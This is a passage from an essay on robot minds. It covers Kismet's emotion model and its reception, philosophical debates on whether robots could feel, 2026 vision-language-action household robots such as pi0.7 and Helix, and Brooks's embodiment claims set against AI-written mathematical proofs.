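| Surprise | accepts | rejects | accepts |

A process with nothing on one of the axes scores zero, so only fear scores above zero. An earlier version averaged all the contributions and failed when Kismet was tired. If tiredness contributes −1000 to arousal (an invented figure) and the toy contributes 1200, the average is 100, which is nearly neutral, so Kismet does not protect itself. In the final version, the fear process ignores tiredness.

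The activation of an emotion is then

activation = E + B + P − D

where E is the score from the previous step, B is a fixed offset that makes the emotion easier or harder to set off, P is a bonus for the emotion already in control, and D is a decay that grows with time. The bonus stops Kismet from flickering between emotions. There are two thresholds, a lower one for showing the emotion and a higher one for acting on it.

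Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 50, P is 150 and the thresholds are 500 and 900, leaving decay aside at first. When the toy appears at some distance, E is 500 and activation is 550. This is above the lower threshold, so Kismet looks afraid, and the bonus then raises activation to 700. If the person brings the toy closer and E reaches 800, activation is 1000, and Kismet shuts its eyes and turns its head away. If the person lowers the toy instead, E drops to zero and the fear fades within seconds. Breazeal gave the facial expression the lower threshold so that people would have a warning.

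The same three numbers also set Kismet's expression by blending nine stored poses of the face. The state that produces the frightened look also makes Kismet turn away, so the look is not a display separate from the control system. That state can also be mistaken, since the toy may be soft and harmless. Breazeal writes that the releasers encode the robot's "current set of beliefs". By a lenient standard the releasers are representations, though most concern only what is in front of the cameras. One responds when a face that Kismet is seeking has been absent for a long time, but this requires only a timer.

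### What people made of it

Breazeal showed 17 people, most of them twelve-year-olds, pictures of seven of Kismet's expressions and asked them to pick the best of ten labels for each. They chose the intended label 71 per cent of the time on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. They recognised sorrow most often, at 83 per cent, and fear least often, at 47 per cent. Another seven people watched videos that also showed Kismet's posture, and they averaged 78 per cent. Breazeal suggests that movement helps, but the evidence is thin because the second group had only seven labels to choose from and each person counted for 14 percentage points.

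In another study, five women, speaking five languages between them, tried to praise, alert, scold and soothe Kismet by tone of voice. All used its face and posture to judge when they had succeeded, and repeated themselves until its expression changed. One kept scolding in a lower and lower voice until Kismet frowned. Several said its dejected look made them feel "terrible" or "guilty".

These trials show that people can read Kismet's expressions and that the robot affects them, but not that it felt any sorrow. Breazeal puts "emotion" in quotation marks when she means the comparison with animals, and she hoped people would treat Kismet as fully socially responsive "before it is genuinely so". She also based its responses on theories of animal and human emotion so that people would find them plausible. Because she designed the resemblance, it is poor evidence that Kismet had feelings.

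Hamilton argues in *On the Possibility of Robots Having Emotions* that a robot can have emotions that function much like ours, while accepting that Kismet lacks subjective feeling. His claim about function seems right. Kismet's fear has typical causes, competes with other states and leads to escape, which is much of how fear works in an animal.

### Dennett's case for a conscious robot

Dennett thought it unlikely that anyone would ever make a robot conscious in just the way people are, but he expected the obstacles to be practical. He answers four reasons for thinking it impossible:

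- *Consciousness needs an immaterial mind.* Magnetism and reproduction once seemed just as mysterious, and physical science explained them. Dennett sees no reason for the brain to be the one exception.
- *It needs organic material.* Perhaps only biochemistry is fast and compact enough. In that case engineers could use organic parts, and no important principle would be at stake.
- *It needs to be born, not made.* An atom-for-atom copy of a person would feel what the person feels. A robot might still need a childhood, because it may be far easier to let one learn than to program an adult.
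- *Robots will always be too simple.* This could be true, but artificial heart valves work well and are much simpler than natural ones.

Dennett (1994) argues in *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* that the best reason to think robots might become conscious is that we are conscious and are "a sort of robot ourselves".

Dennett also thought that things could matter to Cog. Its elbow motors stuck out, and the team planned to cover these "funny bones" with a sensitive skin that would set off an alarm on contact. In Dennett's view, whether such a signal is a pain or a gentle touch depends on what the rest of the system does with it. He admitted that Cog's pains might be crude, "cartoon" pains, but said the same of a clam's or a housefly's. He argued that anyone who denies that they are pains at all now has to explain why, since our reasons for saying that things matter to Cog exactly parallel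 our reasons for saying so of other creatures.

The reasons for attributing feeling to mammals and to robots are not quite the same. We share ancestors and a type of nervous system with other mammals, and nobody designed a dog's yelp to resemble ours. Cog also never became a test case for pain. Bryson recalls that Dennett brought Nikola Grahek, a specialist on pain, to talk to the group, and that Brooks asked whether Cog might need something like pain to protect itself, but none of the students was keen to build it.

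In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett argued that to have beliefs and desires is to be a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by ascribing them. We work out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then expect it to act sensibly. By this test Kismet has a few beliefs at most. "It thinks the toy is dangerous" correctly predicts that Kismet will turn away, but someone who thought so would also watch where the toy went next, and Kismet would not. The test does not directly cover feeling. Dennett held that once we had explained everything a creature can do, report and react to, there would be no further fact about its experience to explain, but many philosophers reject this.

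### Brooks on what may be missing

Brooks agreed with Dennett about the principle. *Flesh and Machines* (Brooks, 2002) argues that because people are machines made of molecules, a machine of silicon and steel could in principle have real emotions and consciousness. Brooks observes that people off the street engage with Kismet in some of the ways they would with a dog. He thinks we resist the comparison with machines partly because we "overanthropomorphize" human beings.

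If people are machines, then some machines feel, but it doesn't follow that a computer running a program could. Searle also called human beings machines that think.

Brooks was puzzled that robots and simulated creatures did not seem more alive. In the book, and in a 2001 essay in *Nature*, he considered four explanations. Researchers might have a few settings wrong, their systems might be too simple, or their computers might be too slow. The fourth, which he took most seriously, was that our models of living things leave something out. He compared this to simulating falling objects without knowing about mass. The objects would fall convincingly, and the error would show only when they collided. He had in mind some unrecognised principle, perhaps a mathematical one, already at work in living things, rather than a soul or new physics.

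Müller objects to the idea of conscious robots of Brooks's kind on the grounds that experience needs a central "I", but his objection applies only to experience. He goes through the abilities that the philosopher Robert Kirk lists as the basic package for a conscious system, such as retaining information, assessing a situation and choosing between courses of action, and finds no argument that any of them requires central control. He is also puzzled that Brooks called consciousness an epiphenomenon, a by-product with no effects of its own, yet expected it to emerge as robots grew more complex.

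The multiple-drafts theory rejects Müller's premise, and Kismet is also a difficult case for him. Kismet selects one emotion over the others, and that emotion can control the whole robot. This is more central control than Allen had, but it hardly brings Kismet closer to feeling afraid.

### A body that must keep itself alive

If nobody played with Kismet for a month, its social drive would go to an extreme, but its motors would be undamaged. For enactivists, who think that mind grows out of the activity of living things, this is the main difference between Kismet and an animal. Evan Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) begins with the single cell, which constantly rebuilds its own molecules and membrane and dies if it stops. Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium needs it to go on existing, whereas a friendly face is good for Kismet because Breazeal gave it a positive number. Ezequiel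 Di Paolo had argued in 2005 that rebuilding itself is not enough for things to go better or worse for an organism. It must also register that it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and act to turn back.

Applied to feeling, the argument is that to feel is to have something matter to you, that things matter only to a being whose own existence is at stake, and that a robot's existence is not at stake in what it does. The last claim is true of Kismet, but engineers could build a robot for which it is false. Grey Walter's robots of around 1950 returned to their hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. An enactivist will answer that such a robot still doesn't make its own parts. It is hard to see why feeling should depend on making one's own parts, and this is the least supported step in the argument. Thompson himself doubted in 2007 that a lone cell experiences anything,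 so self-maintenance would be at most one of the conditions for feeling.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth reaches a similar view from the study of the brain. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he warns that we are quick to see consciousness in anything that seems intelligent or human, a bias that Kismet's face readily triggers. He then questions whether the right computation could ever be enough for consciousness, because unlike a computer's program and hardware, what brain cells do and what they are can't be cleanly separated. He proposes that emotions are predictions the brain makes about the state of the body in order to regulate it and keep it alive, and that this regulation extends down to metabolism. He takes the name "biological naturalism" from Searle and adds a candidate for the causal powers that matter, which Searle did not offer.

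Functionalists had answered arguments of this kind long before. Dennett's remark about organic parts is one answer, and David Chalmers gave a more detailed one in 1995. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to their neighbours just as the neurons did, so you go on saying and doing the same things. If experience depended on living cells, it would have to fade or vanish along the way without your being able to notice, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe. Seth replies that such chips may be impossible. For example, neurons may fire partly to deal with the by-products of their own metabolism, and a chip that copied this exactly would need a metabolism too.

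That reply weakens the thought experiment, but it doesn't show that a neuron's metabolism has anything to do with experience. Everything we know to be conscious is alive, but it also has neurons, a body and ancestors on this planet, so we can't tell from the correlation which of these is essential. Seth doesn't claim to have settled the question. He thinks current kinds of AI are unlikely to be conscious, and that consciousness is more plausible in systems that more closely resemble brains or living things.

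### Fourteen indicators

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that the right computation is enough for consciousness. They then drew a list of 14 indicator properties from the leading scientific theories of what that computation is. Their 2025 paper, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, presents such indicators as reasons to raise or lower one's confidence that a system is conscious, rather than as a test that a system passes or fails.

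Two of the fourteen indicators concern agency and embodiment. Butlin and Long's group counts a system as having agency if it learns from feedback and selects its outputs so as to pursue goals, especially if it responds flexibly when goals compete. A system has embodiment if it models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses that model in perception or control, so a simulated creature could have embodiment while a physical robot lacked it. The group did not assess Kismet, and the verdicts below are only illustrations based on Breazeal's description of the robot.

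| Indicator | Kismet |
|---|---|
| Agency | Half met. Its drives compete and one prevails, but it did not learn from the results |
| Embodiment | Apparently not met. Its designer fixed its responses, and Breazeal describes no model of how its own movements change what it senses |
| Specialised modules working in parallel | Met |
| A limited workspace whose contents are available to all the modules | Barely met. One emotion wins and its three numbers go to the face, voice and posture, but they carry almost no information about what set it off |
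| Monitoring which of its own perceptions are reliable | Barely met. It accepts a tone of voice as soothing only if it is already distressed, which reduces errors |
| A model of its own attention | Apparently not met |

Cog does better than Kismet on embodiment, although it had no emotions. To relearn its eye movements with a new head, it had to find out how each motor command shifted the image, then use this to aim. The 14 indicators don't include an expressive face or a sad posture, so the features that made people apologise to Kismet do not count. The list is also based on the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness, so even a robot that satisfied every indicator would not convince Seth and Thompson that it was conscious.

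## Robots run by vision-language-action models: which tradition they continue

Breazeal set Kismet's drives, thresholds and facial poses by hand. The household robots that companies demonstrated in 2026 learn nearly all such settings in training. They run on vision-language-action (VLA) models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Usually a slower model works out the next step and the VLA carries it out. This arrangement resembles Shakey's planner on top of Allen's reflexes, but most of what these robots can do comes from neither tradition.

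### A sweet potato for the air fryer

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) introduces the company's newest named model and describes a two-armed robot that someone asks to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The company had not recorded any demonstrations of this task. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, explain how the parts of the system work together:

1. A high-level model takes the request, the camera images and the steps so far, and writes the next step, such as "open the air fryer".
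2. An image generator draws how the scene should look shortly afterwards, from up to three of the robot's cameras.
3. The action model takes the written step, the drawings, the current images, up to six earlier frames a second apart, and the positions of the joints. It outputs targets for the joints at the next 50 moments, which is one second of movement on most of the robots.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these targets and then switches to a newer set, which the action model has computed in the meantime.
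5. The generator makes new drawings when the written step changes, or after four seconds.

The action model takes 38 to 127 milliseconds to compute each set of targets, while a set of drawings takes 1.25 seconds. The robot keeps moving while the slower parts run, using the latest text and drawings it has. In four seconds it carries out 200 targets from 8 to 14 separate computations.

If somebody slides the air fryer to the left, the arm can follow because its next set of targets comes from new images. As with Allen, no stored fact needs correcting. But the drawing has a short-lived version of Shakey's problem, because it still shows the air fryer in its old place, perhaps for several seconds, and conflicts with the camera images.

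With only the one-line request, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. Ai and colleagues then trained the high-level model on that person's instructions, without recording any new arm movements, and the robot did roughly as well alone as it had with coaching. This suggests that the robot had mainly lacked the right sequence of steps, which is what a planner is supposed to supply.

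The task was not completely new, however. Physical Intelligence searched the training data and found two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, and some related recordings from an outside dataset. Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data, it is hard to say which tasks are new to a model.

### Three designs

The π0.7 action model has about five billion parameters. Four billion belong to a network Google had already trained on images and text, and 860 million to a smaller network that produces the movements. The training data include demonstrations on many kinds of robot, videos of people, material from the web, and much clumsy or failed robot behaviour. Labels give each episode's speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry test, a model trained with these labels kept improving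 as poorer examples were added, while a model trained without them could get worse.

Google DeepMind divides the work of controlling a robot between two models. A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, talks with people, plans the steps and tracks progress, while a vision-language-action model moves the robot (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) lists text as the reasoning model's only output. When asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, a humanoid robot running the system walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and puts it in the bin.

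*Introducing Helix 02* describes the three networks that the Californian company Figure uses to control its robots. System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction, System 1 sets targets for every joint, and System 0 keeps the robot balanced. System 0 was trained entirely in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

| | Gemini Robotics 2 | π0.7 | Helix 02 |
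|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next step | ER 2, in text | High-level model, in text, with drawings at least every 4 seconds | System 2, in vectors |
| Turning the step into movement | VLA | Action model, with new targets every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on most robots | System 1, 200 times a second |
| Driving the joints | Not described | Simple controller, usually following 50 targets a second | System 0, 1,000 times a second |

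### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar homes

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks in its training data. On new tasks, or tasks new to a particular robot, it succeeds 60 to 80 per cent of the time. For example, it folded a shirt in 80 per cent of trials using two heavy industrial arms for which the team had no laundry data. Ten experienced remote operators who had never folded a shirt with those arms succeeded in 80.6 per cent.

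The folding data came from a smaller robot, whose human operators often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the larger arms, π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits their shape better, rather than simply copying the operators' movements.

Figure tested a newer version, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that the robot had never entered. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a second Chinese report, from 腾讯科技, gives the rules. The robot had to tidy a living room, make a bed or fold towels. It had trained on these three tasks elsewhere, but not with these objects. There was no partial credit, and a single safety intervention counted as a failure.

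These rules make the test harder than it sounds. To tidy the living room, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. A robot that handled each toy correctly 96 per cent of the time would clear a room of 14 toys only about 56 per cent of the time. So one cannot rank Helix 2.5 against π0.7 by their percentages.

A comparison within the experiment is more informative. An otherwise identical network, given the same task data but no earlier training on Figure's recordings of human behaviour, succeeded 9 per cent of the time, which is strong evidence that the recordings helped.

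There is less evidence for the other systems. Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a continuous four-minute run of 61 actions, but The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rates. Parada gives no success rates for Gemini Robotics 2 either. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, October 2026) quotes the company as saying that "real-world robotic applications are not easy".

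### The compromise of the 1990s

By the early 1990s, several roboticists had decided that planners and reflexes each needed the other. Erann Gat's 1998 essay *On Three-Layer Architectures* describes a design that different groups had reached more or less independently. It has three layers:

- *Reactive control* connects sensors to motors in fast loops, such as following a wall, and keeps almost no record of the past.
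- *Sequencing* decides which loops to run, remembers what has happened so far, and responds when a step fails.
- *Planning* searches through possible futures and can take its time, because the other layers carry on without it.

Suppose such a robot has to fetch something from a kitchen. The planner chooses a route, and the sequencer starts the corridor-following loop, which keeps the robot away from the walls. If a door is shut, the sequencer switches to another procedure or requests a new route from the planner. Jonathan Connell, who had programmed Herbert to collect cans without any internal plan, built a hybrid of this kind in 1992 and called it SSS, for servo, subsumption and symbolic.

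Current systems have kept the difference in speeds for the same reason. A robot that is falling over cannot wait a second or more for a model to decide what to do. These systems also still do sequencing, though the slow model now does most of it. Parada reports that ER 2 can detect when a task begins and ends, and that the system can correct itself if a step fails.

Gat also sorted the layers by whether their internal states concerned the present, the past or the future. That division no longer holds. The π0.7 action model takes in current images, several seconds of the past and a picture of the near future together.

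The bigger change is in how the layers communicate. A 1990s planner could reason about doors only because a programmer had given it a symbol for doors and written a procedure for going through one. In a VLA system, training connects the phrase "open the air fryer" with images and movements, so the designers do not have to write a separate procedure for every phrase. This partly answers Brooks's complaint that researchers did the abstraction and left the program only the search. But people still do some of the abstraction. Annotators divided the π0.7 recordings into segments and described each one in words, and the image generator's quality depended heavily on how well they did this.

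### Plans in words, movement in loops

The written steps are the symbolic part. "Open the air fryer" is a structure that combines reusable words, and a person can read it, correct it or replace it. The phrase also designates something in Newell and Simon's sense, since having it lets the robot behave in a way that depends on the air fryer. But the system has no equivalent of the preconditions and delete lists in Shakey's planner. No theorem prover checks that a plan will work, and a bad step may go unnoticed until the robot tries it.

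A robot might also ignore the words and do whatever people usually do in a scene like this one. Ai and colleagues tested this with training data in which rubbish always went into the rubbish bin and dishes into a tub, then asked for the opposite. Earlier models struggled, but π0.7 followed the instruction much better. In another test, the recordings only showed food being moved from a fridge to a microwave, and π0.7 needed the generated drawings to succeed at the reverse. These results show that the words and drawings help control the movement.

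Brooks's influence, or at least a resemblance to his work, is clearest in the fast loops. Allen read its sonars once a second, and π0.7 usually recomputes its movements from fresh images two or three times a second. System 0 in Helix 02 resembles the leg reflexes of Genghis because it responds to the state of the body and has no camera. Brooks's lower layers kept working when a higher one was late, and the π0.7 action model likewise runs without waiting for new text or drawings. Its developers often left out parts of the prompt during training so that the model could manage without them.

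In other respects the design is the opposite of Brooks's, which used separate behaviours. System 1 is a single network that takes input from every sensor and controls every joint. Figure criticises designs that use state machines to join separate controllers for walking and grasping, because lifting an object changes the robot's balance and taking a step changes its reach. Müller thought the main thing that set Brooks apart was the removal of central control, and by that test these robots move back toward the centralised design of Shakey.

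Allen's lowest layer halted the robot when something was directly ahead, without needing the layers above it. By contrast, one safety feature of Gemini Robotics 2 is at the top of the hierarchy, where the reasoning model can detect that a person has come too close and call for a stop. Parada describes this as an addition to traditional physical safety measures, which is sensible because an emergency stop should not have to depend on the slowest part of the machine.

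### The part that belongs to neither side

System 2 sends System 1 a vector rather than a sentence. Training shaped this vector, and no designer assigned it a meaning. It is a distributed representation, in which a pattern across many units carries the information and each unit takes part in many patterns. One cannot read it like a statement in Shakey's list or trace it like a wire in Allen, where Brooks knew what the sender and receiver did with each number. Even in π0.7, the written step becomes vectors as soon as it enters the action model.

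Such representations come from connectionism, and VLA models continue that tradition more than either of the other two. Their readable plans come from symbolic AI, and their repeated sensing comes from behaviour-based robotics. Most of their skill comes from training. In his May 2025 post *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks called the present an "era of big learning" and compared it to "buying a random horse and training it", as opposed to engineering a car.

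Helix 2.5 weakens the connection with symbols further. Helix 02 started from a network already trained on images and text, but according to 腾讯科技, Helix 2.5 started from random numbers and did its general training only on recordings of human behaviour. A robot can therefore learn to make a bed without first training on text, although it may still need that training to follow unusual instructions.

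The drawings in π0.7 are the easiest inner states to interpret in any of these systems. A drawing of an air fryer standing open is about a situation that does not exist yet and guides the arm toward it. The drawing is more like an intention than a belief, because it is not false while the air fryer is shut. It can still be defective if it depicts something the robot cannot bring about. The theorem about world models does not require a separate component of this kind, but π0.7's designers built one.

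### Following a vector field to an action

The action network in π0.7 produces movements by *flow matching*, a method that starts with random numbers and changes them step by step into a usable action. At each step, the network computes the direction and speed at which the numbers should change. These directions and speeds form a vector field, like the arrows on the floor plan of Allen's room. In this respect, the network resembles the dynamical systems that van Gelder thought minds were.

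Flow matching solves a problem with averages. Suppose that half the people in the training recordings reached round a cup 10 centimetres to the left, and half 10 centimetres to the right. A network trained to output the average would drive the gripper into the cup. In flow matching, a program mixes each recorded action with random noise and trains the network to output the direction from the noise to the action. Let *s* be the proportion of action in the mixture, x the present mixed value, and g the average of the recorded actions that could have produced it. The ideal output is then

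rate of change = (g − x) / (1 − s)

The program generates an action by starting with pure noise at s = 0 and moving to s = 1, which Ai and colleagues do in five steps. In this invented example, the noise has a typical size of 5 centimetres and happens to start 2.5 centimetres to the right of the cup. The figures are rounded.

| s | Present value x (cm to the right) | Average target g (cm to the right) |
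|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 0.6 | 3.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.8 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | |

At first the value drifts toward the middle, because both sides are still possible. By s = 0.6 it has effectively settled on the right, and it finishes there. If it had started at 2.5 centimetres to the left, it would have finished on the left. The housefly's behaviour changes in a similar way when two objects move apart. In the real system the point moves through 700 dimensions instead of one, because two six-jointed arms with grippers need 14 numbers for each of 50 moments.

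However, *s* tracks progress in computing the plan, not the robot's time, and the gripper never passes through the positions in the table. The model computes all 50 moments of the movement together, so stopping at s = 0.4 would leave a noisy plan for the whole reach, not an arm that had completed 40 per cent of it. The camera images stay fixed during the five steps, so changes in the room during those steps cannot affect the process, and the arm is meanwhile carrying out an earlier plan. By contrast, the arms of Van Gelder's governor moved in the same time as the engine, and the arms and engine affected each other throughout.

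The image generator in π0.7 is also trained by flow matching, and it produces an image in 25 steps. An image does not unfold in time, so using a vector field is not enough to make a system dynamical in van Gelder's sense. Whether the output is an image or an action, a digital computer carries out a fixed number of steps.

A better argument for treating the robot as a dynamical system concerns the whole loop. The arm's movements change the images, which change the next set of targets, so robot and kitchen are coupled in the way Beer described. The method can also be designed to make the two kinds of time coincide. In 2025, Sunshine Jiang and colleagues proposed a *streaming flow policy*, in which the path through the vector field is itself the robot's path, and the robot can begin to move before the computation has finished. This is closer to what van Gelder had in mind, although a digital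 computer still calculates the field.

### Brooks on touch

Brooks has not welcomed these robots as successors to his own. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands well from the data companies are collecting, however much they spend, because most of it records how people's hands look and move but not what they feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly a thousand of them in each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment by the physiologist Roland Johansson in which a person picked up and lit a match. With her fingertips numbed, she took about four times as long, although she could still see.

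He adds that networks that recognise speech and images succeeded after engineers had spent decades learning to record sound and pictures and prepare them for a computer. There is no comparable tradition for touch, so more video will not make up for what is missing.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in February that Brooks considered the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". But in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks predicts that there will be plenty of machines called humanoid robots in fifteen years, though he expects them to look like neither today's humanoids nor people.

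The results of 2026 count against some of this. Ai and colleagues list images and joint positions as the inputs for π0.7, with no touch sensors, yet it makes espresso, peels vegetables and folds laundry. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that robots learned to navigate cluttered spaces from human video alone, and the homes experiment shows that recordings of people can also improve tidying and bed-making. Such data is therefore useful for a fair range of chores, contrary to any reading of Brooks on which it would be nearly useless.

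But few of these chores depend on fine touch, since a robot can see a towel or a toy throughout. In the shirt-folding comparison, the robot also matched only people operating two industrial arms by remote control, which is a much easier standard than an ordinary person folding a shirt by hand.

Figure's hardware is better evidence about touch, and it partly supports Brooks. Helix 02 has cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that respond to a force of three grams. With these, it unscrewed a bottle cap, took a single pill from a box, pushed five millilitres from a syringe and picked metal parts out of a pile. Figure says its robots couldn't do such work before, so it in effect agrees that the head cameras were not enough. The demonstrations show that a network can learn to use touch, but without success rates, they don't show how reliably. Parada still describes human-level dexterity as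 something Google DeepMind is working toward.

Brooks's prediction therefore holds up reasonably well for robot hands but less well for housework. A general test would give a robot a drawer of unfamiliar small, slippery and tangled objects and compare its performance with that of a person using bare hands.

### Theorems without a body

Brooks's older claim was much broader. In *Intelligence without Representation*, he wrote that mobility, acute vision and the ability to survive in a changing world "provide a necessary basis for the development of true intelligence". Oren Etzioni answered him in 1993 in *Intelligence without Robots*. Etzioni agreed that researchers should build complete agents for real surroundings, but thought those surroundings could be software. His group was building a "softbot" that worked in the UNIX operating system. It acted through commands such as moving a file,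 and sensed through commands such as listing a directory. Other users could change things without warning, so it had to plan with incomplete information, as a robot does. Etzioni concluded that robotics was neither necessary nor sufficient as a foundation for AI research.

Alan Turing considered the same choice in 1948. He discussed a machine with cameras and wheels that could roam the countryside, judged it too slow and expensive, and proposed starting with a "brain" that had little or no body. He suggested games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics as suitable subjects, though he worried that learning a language might depend too much on senses and movement. Brooks returned to Turing's views in a September 2025 post.

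Turing was right about mathematics but too cautious about language. On 23 November 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It is an algebraic counterpart of the more famous P ≠ NP, which is still open. The theorem concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are quick ways to compute the determinant of a very large table, but according to the theorem, no procedure built only from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs have versions for Lean, a program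 that checks every step. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called the theorem "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

Systems that prove such a theorem reason at a very high level by any ordinary standard, yet they did not first learn to move about or survive in the physical world. So Brooks's claim is false if "true intelligence" includes mathematical research. He could reply that true intelligence has to include coping with the physical world, but that would make his claim true by definition.

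A weaker version of the claim is harder to dismiss, because the models learned from text written by people with bodies. Lakoff and Johnson's theory, which inspired Cog, holds that even abstract concepts grow out of bodily movement. If so, the models may have acquired the results of embodiment from that text without needing bodies of their own. Nobody has built a comparable system without drawing on human writing, so the evidence as of 2026 cannot rule this out, though it does show that each new machine need not repeat the process.

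Brooks argued from evolution that moving about is the hard part and that reasoning is fairly simple afterwards. For machines, he was right about which is harder. Two months after Figure reported that Helix 2.5 had failed in 44 per cent of its trials, AI proved a theorem that had resisted mathematicians for over forty years. But machines did not have to master movement before they could reason, which undercuts Brooks's reason for building robots first.

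The gap may also be partly due to the supply of data. People have written down a great deal of mathematics but have had little reason to record how they fold towels. Figure is now collecting about 35 minutes of human behaviour every second. If success in unfamiliar homes keeps rising with the amount of such data, then the gap was due more to a shortage of training data than to the difficulty of manual skill itself. Brooks would expect the gains not to extend to fine handwork until the recordings include touch.

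Etzioni's view holds up better, though not completely. Software did turn out to be enough of a world for research on advanced reasoning, but his softbot belonged to the classical tradition of explicit planning, while the systems that proved the theorem are trained networks. His argument was also about where to do research, so its success does not settle whether a model without a body has states that are about cups and kitchens. Proving a theorem is poor evidence on that question, because even a mathematician with a body cannot see or touch a permanent.
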